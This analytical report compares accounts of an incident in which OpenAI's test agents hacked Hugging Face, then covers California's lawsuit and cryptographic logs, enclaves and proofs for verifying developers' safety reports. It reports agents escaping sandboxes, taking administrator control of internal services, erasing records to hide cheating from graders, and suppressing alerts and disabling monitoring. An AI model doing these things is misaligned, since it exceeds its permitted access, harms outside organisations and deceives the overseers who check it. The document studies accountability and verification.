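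OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and added to the announcement on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August it published a fuller account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own analysis the same day. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the fifth account.

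| Point | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR and Redwood, 26 August | California, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attacker's agents, model unknown | Models "hyperfocused" on solving a test | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents | Mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored | The "entirely foreseeable" result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment |
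| Number of agents | A "swarm", not counted | Not counted; two models | Agents running on two models | About 1,200 exchanging messages, about 700 in the attack | "Hundreds" |
| Monitoring | – | OpenAI's security team found the activity | Staff saw signs from May onwards | Signs before 7 July were outside the scope | OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks |
| When OpenAI knew | – | No date | Suspicious activity on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Outside the scope | Only after Hugging Face told it |

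Some of these differences are harmless. "Hundreds" is compatible with 700. Hugging Face described an attack over a weekend, OpenAI dated it to 11–13 July, and California says it lasted about two and a half days. All three can be right, because 11 July was a Saturday.

The accounts of the agents' motive are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. The hundreds of agents may have had different aims, so both accounts could be partly right. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better wouldn't stop an agent that wants to study the scorer.

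OpenAI and California mostly draw different conclusions from the same evidence. OpenAI called the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks played a large part. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. These figures support OpenAI's explanation of the cause but not its description of the incident as rare, since more than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved.

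OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On 21 July the company described it as "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests a coming product. A week later OpenAI said it was an internal prototype "never intended for public release". The correction is dated and appears on the same page as the original, so readers can see what changed.

The 28 July update also said OpenAI had deactivated the prototype. According to the technical report, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same model family the next day and shut it down. The statement was true if "the prototype" meant a single checkpoint, but a reader could easily have thought the whole family was off.

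### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report gives the most detailed public timeline of its own response.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw instances of disallowed internet access | – |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing an internal service during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
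| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of that service | OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI began an investigation |
| 20 July | The investigation turned up Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies found that their cases matched |

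Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a similar account of the last step, based on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

This timeline casts doubt on a sentence in OpenAI's first statement. After describing how a model found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert of 19 July, however, concerned the agents' actions on OpenAI's own systems. According to the technical report, those actions "were not part of" the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Most readers of the statement would instead conclude that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face.

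The sentence is at least misleading. In its favour, OpenAI called its findings preliminary and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. The technical report later gave readers the facts they needed to correct that impression.

California's account doesn't match the timeline either. The California Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI had its own alert first and then approached Hugging Face. OpenAI may have told the state something different from what it told the public, which would be a serious contradiction, or the state's lawyers may have shortened the story and got it slightly wrong. OpenAI's written answers to the state would show which happened.

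Neither version establishes who knew which facts. By 5 July, OpenAI's incident responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". That may be true. The customer inquiry of 17 July is consistent with it, because a company that knew its own agents were responsible probably wouldn't have asked whether it was a victim. But outsiders can't check the claim without the responders' reports and messages, and Hugging Face's logs don't help.

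OpenAI disclosed these missed signs itself and conceded that some "could have triggered an earlier response". The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's own report.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July, and they produced 91 pages of analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They studied how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

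That period covers the attack but none of the disputed decisions around it. The May sightings, the 27 June decision not to stop the test and the 5 July discovery all came earlier, and the 19 July alert came later. The analysis is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff knew, which is the only account the public has.

The two reports of 26 August are also not fully independent, because OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. A regulator should read the terms of the outside assessment before relying on either report. OpenAI had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so it is worth checking for a similar right here.

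OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its key findings. Because CrowdStrike worked in support of OpenAI's outside lawyers, OpenAI may be able to claim that some of CrowdStrike's work is legally privileged and withhold it from the state.

### Subpoenas and other ways to get records

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. He served an investigative subpoena at the end of that month (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued about seven weeks later.

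An investigative subpoena lets the attorney general demand documents and answers before suing anyone. If a company refuses or sends too little, he can ask a court to enforce the demand, but that takes time, and the company can argue that the demand is too broad.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with only a little already public material, blog posts the state calls "self-serving", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that describe selected incidents in general terms. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

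If this description is accurate, the state mostly received finished accounts that OpenAI had written for outsiders. Those can show what OpenAI told a recipient and when, but the state needed the records OpenAI wrote them from to learn what the company's staff had already found out by then.

The lawsuit gives California stronger tools, because both sides in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a party to comply. Suing is therefore partly a way to get records, even if the state never wins a penalty. California may also be able to get some of the evidence from other organisations.

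| Disputed point | Records that could settle it | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| What staff knew before the attack | Incident reports and on-call messages from 26 May, 27 June and 5 July | Probably nobody |
| How OpenAI learned of its role | Emails and call notes from 17–20 July | Hugging Face |
| What the agents did | Logs of their actions, messages and reasoning | Hugging Face for its own systems; METR and Redwood for 7–13 July |
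| How isolated the test was | Network settings for each test on the relevant dates | Probably nobody |
| What OpenAI told its overseers | Papers and minutes of its Safety and Security Committee | Probably nobody |
| What the "80 incidents" were | OpenAI's answer to the state and its internal list of cases | The attorney general, for the answer; affected organisations, for their own cases |

The committee's papers could be especially useful because they should show what management believed before the dispute with California began. OpenAI wrote in July that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and their impact. Bonta may also have another way to ask for the papers, because he was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks, that agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety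 and security.

### The assurances that California calls misleading

California objects to several public assurances. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, had suitable safeguards throughout development, and monitored its models robustly. It also said its sandboxes (closed test environments) were strong enough to prevent real-world damage.

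The state contrasts these with signs that it says OpenAI ignored or missed in the weeks before the attack. It also cites similar incidents involving other organisations, including the one in Australia, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims that a party believes but may not know first-hand.

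The complaint also covers later events. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that it describes OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is strong evidence about the monitoring in October, but it would show that an assurance from the spring was false only if the same weakness already existed then.

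The assurances differ in how well they hold up:

- **Robust monitoring.** OpenAI did have monitoring, and it produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The worst failure was on 27 June, when people investigated an alert and let the test continue. However, KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.
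- **Constant oversight.** Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for more than two days, and OpenAI's first alert came six days after the attack ended. If OpenAI used words as strong as "constant" about these tests, it would struggle to defend them.
- **Strong sandboxes.** An assurance from before May may have been reasonable at the time. Once a team had seen agents reach the internet, it was out of date for that environment. OpenAI still described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment" on 21 July, in the same statement that announced the escape.

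The state paraphrases the assurances in the opening paragraphs of the complaint, without giving dates or sources. A court will need the exact words, as will anyone filling in a claim register, because "We monitor our models" could refer to ChatGPT, to research prototypes or to both. OpenAI had removed many of its usual safeguards from this test to measure what the models could do.

The distinction between products and research is OpenAI's best defence on this point. OpenAI reported that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions used in its products. But it attributed this result to ChatGPT's setup in one passage of the technical report, and attributed what looks like the same result to the setup of Codex, its programming tool, in another. OpenAI may have run two experiments or misnamed one. It also called the Codex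 results preliminary, so they aren't yet firm evidence that customers were safe.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that lets authorised public bodies and officers stop a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes a public nuisance as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The title page does not cite SB 53.

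SB 53 could still be part of the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. No allegation of an SB 53 breach appears in the press coverage of the suit or the introduction to the complaint. Citing the suit as the first SB 53 case would require finding a paragraph in the complaint that alleges one.

The older laws probably suit these facts better. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a false claim about a sandbox might not qualify. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that OpenAI meant to. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said.

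It is also unknown whether OpenAI filed an incident report under SB 53. No public source shows one, but the law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the lack of a public copy is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't file one.

OpenAI may not have been required to report the incident. Nobody has reported a death or injury, which rules out most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The remaining possibility is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that models in the incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating from automated graders. California could argue that this qualifies because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the attempts it observed didn't affect the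 logs its graders and monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

If a report was due and the 15 days ran from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. The 15 days would have started after that date if OpenAI discovered the deception only in its later review. The attorney general could ask the Office of Emergency Services whether it received a report.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and civil penalties. KPBS calls the money "damages", a looser term than the complaint uses. IBTimes UK puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends much more on what the court counts as a violation than on the number of incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant,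 the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a violation by each defendant for every customer who received a misleading assurance, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

### How "over 80 times" became "80 other cyber incidents"

The most quoted number in the case changed within a day of the filing:

- **The complaint:** OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing".
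- **Bonta's statement,** as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes it: the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents".
- **His office's announcement,** according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*: the attack was one of at least 80 reported "cyber incidents".
- **A Paraguayan newspaper:** ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por supuestos riesgos al público durante sus pruebas* (2026) has at least 80 cyber incidents, counted by the attorney general's office.
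- **A legal news service:** Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, has the Hugging Face attack and "at least 80 other cyber incidents".

The change from "lost control" to "cyber incidents" matters much more than the small changes in the total, from more than 80 to exactly 80 and then to at least 81. An agent that browses a website against its instructions may count as out of control, but it hasn't necessarily attacked anyone. Many readers of the later versions will imagine 80 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

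ABC Color also wrongly attributed the count to the attorney general's office. The complaint presents the figure as OpenAI's admission. An admission like this is useful evidence because companies rarely exaggerate their own failures. A count by the attorney general's office would mean that the state had examined the cases, but the state complains that OpenAI won't give it the details. IBTimes UK correctly explained that these were cases reported by the company, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

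The complaint gives OpenAI's answer secondhand, and OpenAI may have used a different term from "lost control". The complaint's introduction doesn't define the phrase or give the period the count covers. The figure can't be a count of individual agents, because the Hugging Face attack alone involved about 700. It might count test runs, days or groups of related events. The register entry should name OpenAI as the speaker and the attorney general as the recipient, with "Not disclosed" under the definition and the period.

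According to KPBS, the figure is higher than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers have found. This doesn't by itself show that OpenAI misled the public, since a company can publish some cases without claiming they are the only ones. OpenAI came closest to such a claim in its update of 28 July, which described "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services and said that the company had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both statements could be true even if there were also 80 milder losses of control. But a reader who took them as a summary of the whole problem would now want to know about the other cases.

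OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October. That number doesn't conflict with the figure of 80 either, because one incident can affect several organisations.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. He told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, citing its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new process for identifying misbehaviour. OpenAI said that it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

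The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But OpenAI's own assurances could still have been misleading, as the charge against it alleges. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the attack as a rare combination of events. If every major developer has identified the same problem, California could more easily argue that OpenAI should have expected it.

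OpenAI's point about transparency is stronger. Much of the public evidence against the company, including the 27 June decision to let the test continue, comes from its own technical report. If the state uses such reports mainly to build lawsuits, other developers may publish less. California can reply that a company shouldn't escape responsibility by disclosing only some of its failures, and that state investigators asked for the rest.

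OpenAI's thin response after seven weeks isn't necessarily obstruction, because companies often hand over records in stages and negotiate what a subpoena covers. The subpoenas, OpenAI's written objections and a list of what it withheld and why could largely settle whether it cooperated, by showing whether it was still producing records or had refused.

The claims against OpenAI are still allegations. When IBTimes UK reported on the suit the day after it was filed, no court had ruled on whether the company broke the law or created a public nuisance.

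## Giving every recipient the same record with hashes and public logs

A regulator can subpoena a developer's records, but that doesn't show whether other recipients were given the same ones. Services Australia, Hugging Face and California's attorney general have all heard from OpenAI about its agents. None of them can easily compare the documents it received with the others', mainly because confidentiality often prevents recipients from sharing what a developer has told them.

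A developer creates a *split view*, also called equivocation in computer science, when it gives recipients different versions of a record that is supposed to be the same for everyone. Recipients can detect this by comparing short codes computed from their copies, without showing each other any of the text.

### Hashing a record with a salt

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma in practice gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. Two recipients of an incident report can therefore check that they have the same file by comparing their hashes over the phone.

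A hash mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because copies of the same report can have different hashes. For example, exporting a report to PDF twice can give two hashes, because the file may contain the time of the export. To avoid false alarms, the developer has to hash the text in a fixed, simple format.

The hash of a short record can reveal its contents. Suppose a record contains only the number of successful attacks in 200 attempts. There are 201 possible values, so anyone who sees the hash can compute all 201 hashes and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a *salt*, a long random number, to the record before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has more than 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Recipients allowed to read the record get the text and the salt, so they can recompute the hash, while everyone else sees only the hash.

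Every recipient of a record must get the same salt, or their hashes won't match. But different records need different salts, because someone who learned a shared salt from one record could use it to guess the contents of the others.

A hash also lets a recipient check later that a text hasn't changed since the hash was sent. OpenAI's email of 10 September to Services Australia and its later apology differ on whether the agent took credentials. If the email had included a salted hash of the notes from OpenAI's review, the agency could now ask for the notes, check that nobody had edited them since, and see whether they already mentioned credentials on 10 September.

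### Eight records under one root

A developer with thousands of records doesn't have to send out thousands of hashes. It can combine them in a Merkle tree, which produces a single *root* hash for the whole set. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact recipe. For eight records, it works like this:

1. Hash each record, which gives H1 to H8.
2. Join neighbouring hashes and hash each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78.
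3. Do the same again, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. Hash those two together to get the root.

The hashing method puts one marker byte in front of every record and a different one in front of every pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

The developer then digitally signs the root, together with the number of records and the time. Only the developer can produce this signature, but anyone can check it. A recipient with a signed root can therefore prove to a court or another recipient that the developer issued it.

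Suppose a hospital receives record 6 and wants to know whether it belongs to the signed set. The developer sends an *inclusion proof*, which contains the hashes the hospital needs to compute the root from its record.

| Step | Hospital has | Developer supplies | Hospital computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H6, from the record and its salt | H5 | H56 |
| 2 | H56 | H78 | H5678 |
| 3 | H5678 | H1234 | The root |

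If the result equals the signed root, record 6 is in the set. The hospital needed three hashes, or 96 bytes, and learned nothing about the contents of the other seven records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, includes a proof of the same size for another eight-record tree.

Each time the log doubles in size, its proofs grow by one hash, so a proof for a log of about a million (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

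### Extending the log without rewriting it

Here, a log is a list of records that the developer can add to but can't secretly edit. Recipients check for edits with a *consistency proof*, which links an earlier root hash to a later one.

Suppose a customer has H1234, the root for the first four records. After adding four more, the developer sends the customer the new signed root and one hash, H5678. The customer hashes H1234 and H5678 together and should get the new root. If the developer had altered record 2 in the meantime, H1234 would be different in the new tree, and the developer could not produce a hash that combined with the customer's H1234 to give the new root.

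If the customer's earlier root covered six records, the proof would need three hashes. H1234 and H56 give the old root, and adding H78 gives the new one. Under Laurie and colleagues' general limit, a proof for a log of about a million records needs at most 21 hashes.

When a developer finds a mistake, it adds a corrected record and leaves the old one in place. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that anyone who learns of a change register a new statement under the same subject. A recipient that follows the log can then see that record 2 has a successor, even if it needs permission to read the new record. This is more dependable than emailing a correction, because the developer doesn't have to remember everyone who received the original.

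Every recipient can also see from the signed root how many records exist. If OpenAI had kept one record per incident, California would have known the total without asking, and so would an affected company that could read only its own record. They would still have needed OpenAI's definition of an incident to interpret the total.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that data about a public log can reveal when and in what order people added entries. For example, a dozen new entries on a Sunday night would suggest that something had gone wrong. A developer can hide this pattern by adding records in regular batches padded with blank ones, but the number of entries would then be less useful.

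### Two fields for a customer, ten for a regulator

*Selective disclosure* lets a developer show a customer and a regulator different parts of a record, and lets both check that the parts come from the same record. Customers and regulators rarely need the same details, so a system that forced the developer to show both the whole record would be of little use.

Suppose an incident record has ten fields, such as the date, the model version, the systems entered, the credentials taken and the attack technique. The developer hashes each field with its own salt, combines the ten hashes into one, and adds the result to the log as record 6. It then gives each recipient the fields that recipient is allowed to see.

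| | Customer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in readable form, with their salts | 2 | 10 |
| Hashes standing in for hidden fields | 8 | 0 |
| Hashes in the inclusion proof | 3 | 3 |
| Result | The signed root | The same signed root |

The customer computes hashes for the two fields it can read and combines them with the eight hashes it received to get the hash for record 6. The regulator, which can read all ten fields, computes the same hash. If the developer had written "none" under credentials in the customer's version and "two access keys" in the regulator's, the hashes for that field would differ, and so would the roots. The customer could detect the difference even if the developer had hidden that field from it.

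Selective disclosure also makes omissions visible. If a summary describes only six of 40 tests, readers may not learn that the other 34 exist. In a record with one field per test, they would see 34 hashes in place of the other results. The developer should leave the field labels readable, so that a customer who sees "field 7, credentials taken: withheld" knows what to ask about.

The method covers only what recipients get from the shared record. A developer can still tell a customer something different in a separate letter. Logging that letter would prove that the developer wrote it, but wouldn't show that it agrees with the letter to the regulator. Developers would have to base their letters on the logged fields and cite the field for each claim so that readers could check it.

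### Why recipients have to compare roots

A developer can still keep two logs. It could give the regulator the root of a log in which the agent took credentials, and the customer the root of one in which it didn't. Both signatures would be genuine, and the developer could extend both logs for years with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can evade all their checks by showing different views of the log to different people, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

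The developer can't merge the two logs again, though. David Mazières and Dennis Shasha described this property, which became known as fork consistency, in 2002 for file servers that their users don't trust. Once the server has shown two users different histories, it must keep them separate permanently, because either user would notice if the other's later changes appeared in their own version. If the users compared histories even once, even years later, they would discover the split.

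Two recipients can easily check whether they were given the same records by comparing their roots. If the roots cover the same number of records, they should be identical. If one covers six records and the other eight, the recipients can ask the developer for a consistency proof, which it can't produce if the first six records differ. Two different signed roots for the same number of records prove to anyone that the developer gave out different versions, so it can't dismiss the complaint as a recipient's mistake.

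The chance of detecting that a developer has given out different versions of a record depends on how many recipients compare their copies. Suppose one of six recipients has a different version. If two recipients chosen at random compare copies, the chance of detection is 1/3, because 5 of the 15 possible pairs include the recipient with the different version. If three compare, the chance is 1/2, because 10 of the 20 possible groups include that recipient. If the developer instead gives one version to three recipients and another to the other three, the chance is 3/5 when two compare (9 of 15 pairs) and 9/10 when three compare (18 of 20 groups).

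| Recipients who compare | One of six has a different version | Two of six | Three of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A developer that deceives only one recipient is therefore the hardest to catch. Repeating the comparison helps a lot because the split is permanent. If a new random pair of recipients compares roots every month, the chance of finding a single recipient with a different record is 91% after six months and 99% after a year.

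These figures assume that the developer can't predict who will compare. It might guess that two regulators talk to each other but a small software firm talks to nobody, and then lie only to the firm. It is safer for every recipient to compare roots, which is easy because a root is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing confidential. The developer could print the latest root in every filing, email and system card. Posting it on a website is less reliable, because whoever runs the site can show different pages to different visitors.

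Recipients who don't want to contact each other can rely on *witnesses*. A witness is an independent organisation, such as a university or a government AI institute, that receives each new root, checks that it extends the last one it saw, and adds its own signature. Recipients accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are five witnesses and recipients require three signatures, any two sets of three signers share at least one witness, so the developer could get signatures for two different logs only if a shared witness broke the rules. If recipients required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to break the rules, but recipients couldn't accept new roots while two witnesses were offline.

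### Web certificates and the SCITT standard

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of this kind. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. An authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked can issue a certificate to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities put their certificates in public logs, so the bank can look for any that it didn't request. The first version, RFC 6962, appeared in 2013. Laurie and colleagues published its replacement, RFC 9162, as an experimental specification in December 2021. They left the comparison of roots, which they call "gossip", to further research.

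Certificate logs don't prevent certificate authorities from issuing bad certificates, but browsers can refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which gives the authorities a strong reason to use one. Nothing yet enforces the logging of safety reports as browsers do for certificates. Safety reports are also harder to check. Certificates are public, so anyone can inspect the whole log, while most incident records are confidential. A bank can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested, but a customer who reads a false test result usually has nothing to compare it with.

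The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has since generalised the idea. Its architecture is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Birkholz and colleagues wrote it with software suppliers in mind, but say that it also works for other kinds of statements. It divides the work between three parties:

- An **issuer**, such as a developer, signs a statement. If the text is too sensitive to share, it can sign a hash of the text.
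- A **transparency service** checks the signature and its own admission rules, adds the statement to a log and returns a signed receipt, which contains an inclusion proof.
- A **relying party**, such as a regulator or customer, checks the receipt, which it can do without contacting the service.

If a separate organisation runs the transparency service, a developer can't create two logs without that organisation's help. The developer can also register one statement with several services, and a cautious recipient can ask for a receipt from each, so that all the services would have to collude to deceive that recipient. Birkholz and colleagues require the log to have no forks but let each implementation decide how to guarantee this, so witnesses or comparisons are still necessary.

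The architecture became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed a companion specification for the software interface as approved and with the editors. It also listed 39 related documents, many of them about AI. Their titles cover criteria that developers set before running an evaluation, logs that contain only hashes, selective disclosure for records of agents' actions, and the release of model weights. Nearly all are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and the IETF does not endorse. They show that engineers are interested in the problem, but not that any company has adopted a solution.

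### Signing a model

A hash can also identify a model. In model signing, the developer hashes the files that contain the weights and signs the result. A customer who downloads the weights can recompute the hash to check that they are the ones the developer released.

A hash of the model's weights would make the "model version" field of a claim register much more precise. If AISI's two results for Claude Mythos Preview had each been published with a hash, readers could have seen at once that the weights were different.

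A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, though, so they can't recompute the hash. If Google had published one hash for Deep Think and another for Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Midas Project would still have had to trust that Google was running the models it named. A hash also can't show how similar two models are, because compressing the weights to save memory changes the hash as completely as replacing the model does. And the hash of the weights doesn't cover filters and instructions that run outside the model, though the success rate can be 3% or 31% depending on them.

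### Tests inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose contents even the owner of the computer can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a model without the developer and the auditor having to trust each other:

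1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions, and the auditor loads them into the enclave in encrypted form.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The processor signs an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the result and attestation go into a public log.
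5. Users who later send a request to the model, also in an enclave, can check that the model answering them is the one with that result.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them. Any recipient can check the attestation, so the developer can't report 3% to one and 31% to another for the same run. If the safeguards are separate software, they also have to be inside the enclave and covered by the hashes, because otherwise the attestation wouldn't show whether they were on.

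Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that they had to compress to fit into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), and produced toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6%. A compressed model can therefore be noticeably worse than the one customers use, which weakens any claim about the full version that relies on tests of the compressed one.

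| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor with the same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

The prototype costs 48 times as much as a GPU at the prices in the paper's table. The introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with the ordinary processor. At the table's rates, a test in which the model writes 10 million tokens would cost $580 and take about nine weeks on one enclave, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the GPU. The delay is the bigger obstacle, since most developers could afford $580. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves, although at the time these GPUs couldn't be combined to run a model too large for one.

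Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have broken into such enclaves before. Running the test on several companies' hardware would let recipients choose which attestation to believe, but it would give thieves more places to steal the weights from, because breaking one enclave would be enough. The prototype ran 500 short prompts per test, and long tests in which an agent attacks a simulated network would need much more machinery inside the enclave.

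### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a certain hash scored 90% on a public test while keeping the weights secret, and no one checking the proof would have to trust a hardware company.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early general system for proving a model's test results. The software translates a model into a long list of arithmetic steps. For each test question, it produces a proof that the model with a given hash gave a particular answer. The developer can publish all the proofs together, but this also reveals every answer, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The developer can instead publish only the score, with an extra proof that it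 added up the answers correctly.

The same technique can check a model after the test. A customer who suspects that the developer has switched models can ask the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the tested weights. Because proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the customer gets the answer immediately and the proof later. Random challenges would give some assurance about all the answers with a fraction of the computation needed to prove each one.

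South and colleagues demonstrated the system on small models, including a language model and one that recognises handwritten digits. Language models take especially large amounts of computing to prove because each token needs its own proof. A developer can prove many tokens in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing.

Later work has used larger models and more efficient methods. *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report overhead for Llama-2, an open model from 2023, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measures the older GPT-2.

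| Method and model | Time to prove | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler, Llama-2-7B, one token | 2,646 seconds | – | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B, one pass through the model | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit to the weights | – | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens, 32 processor threads | 526 seconds | – | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |

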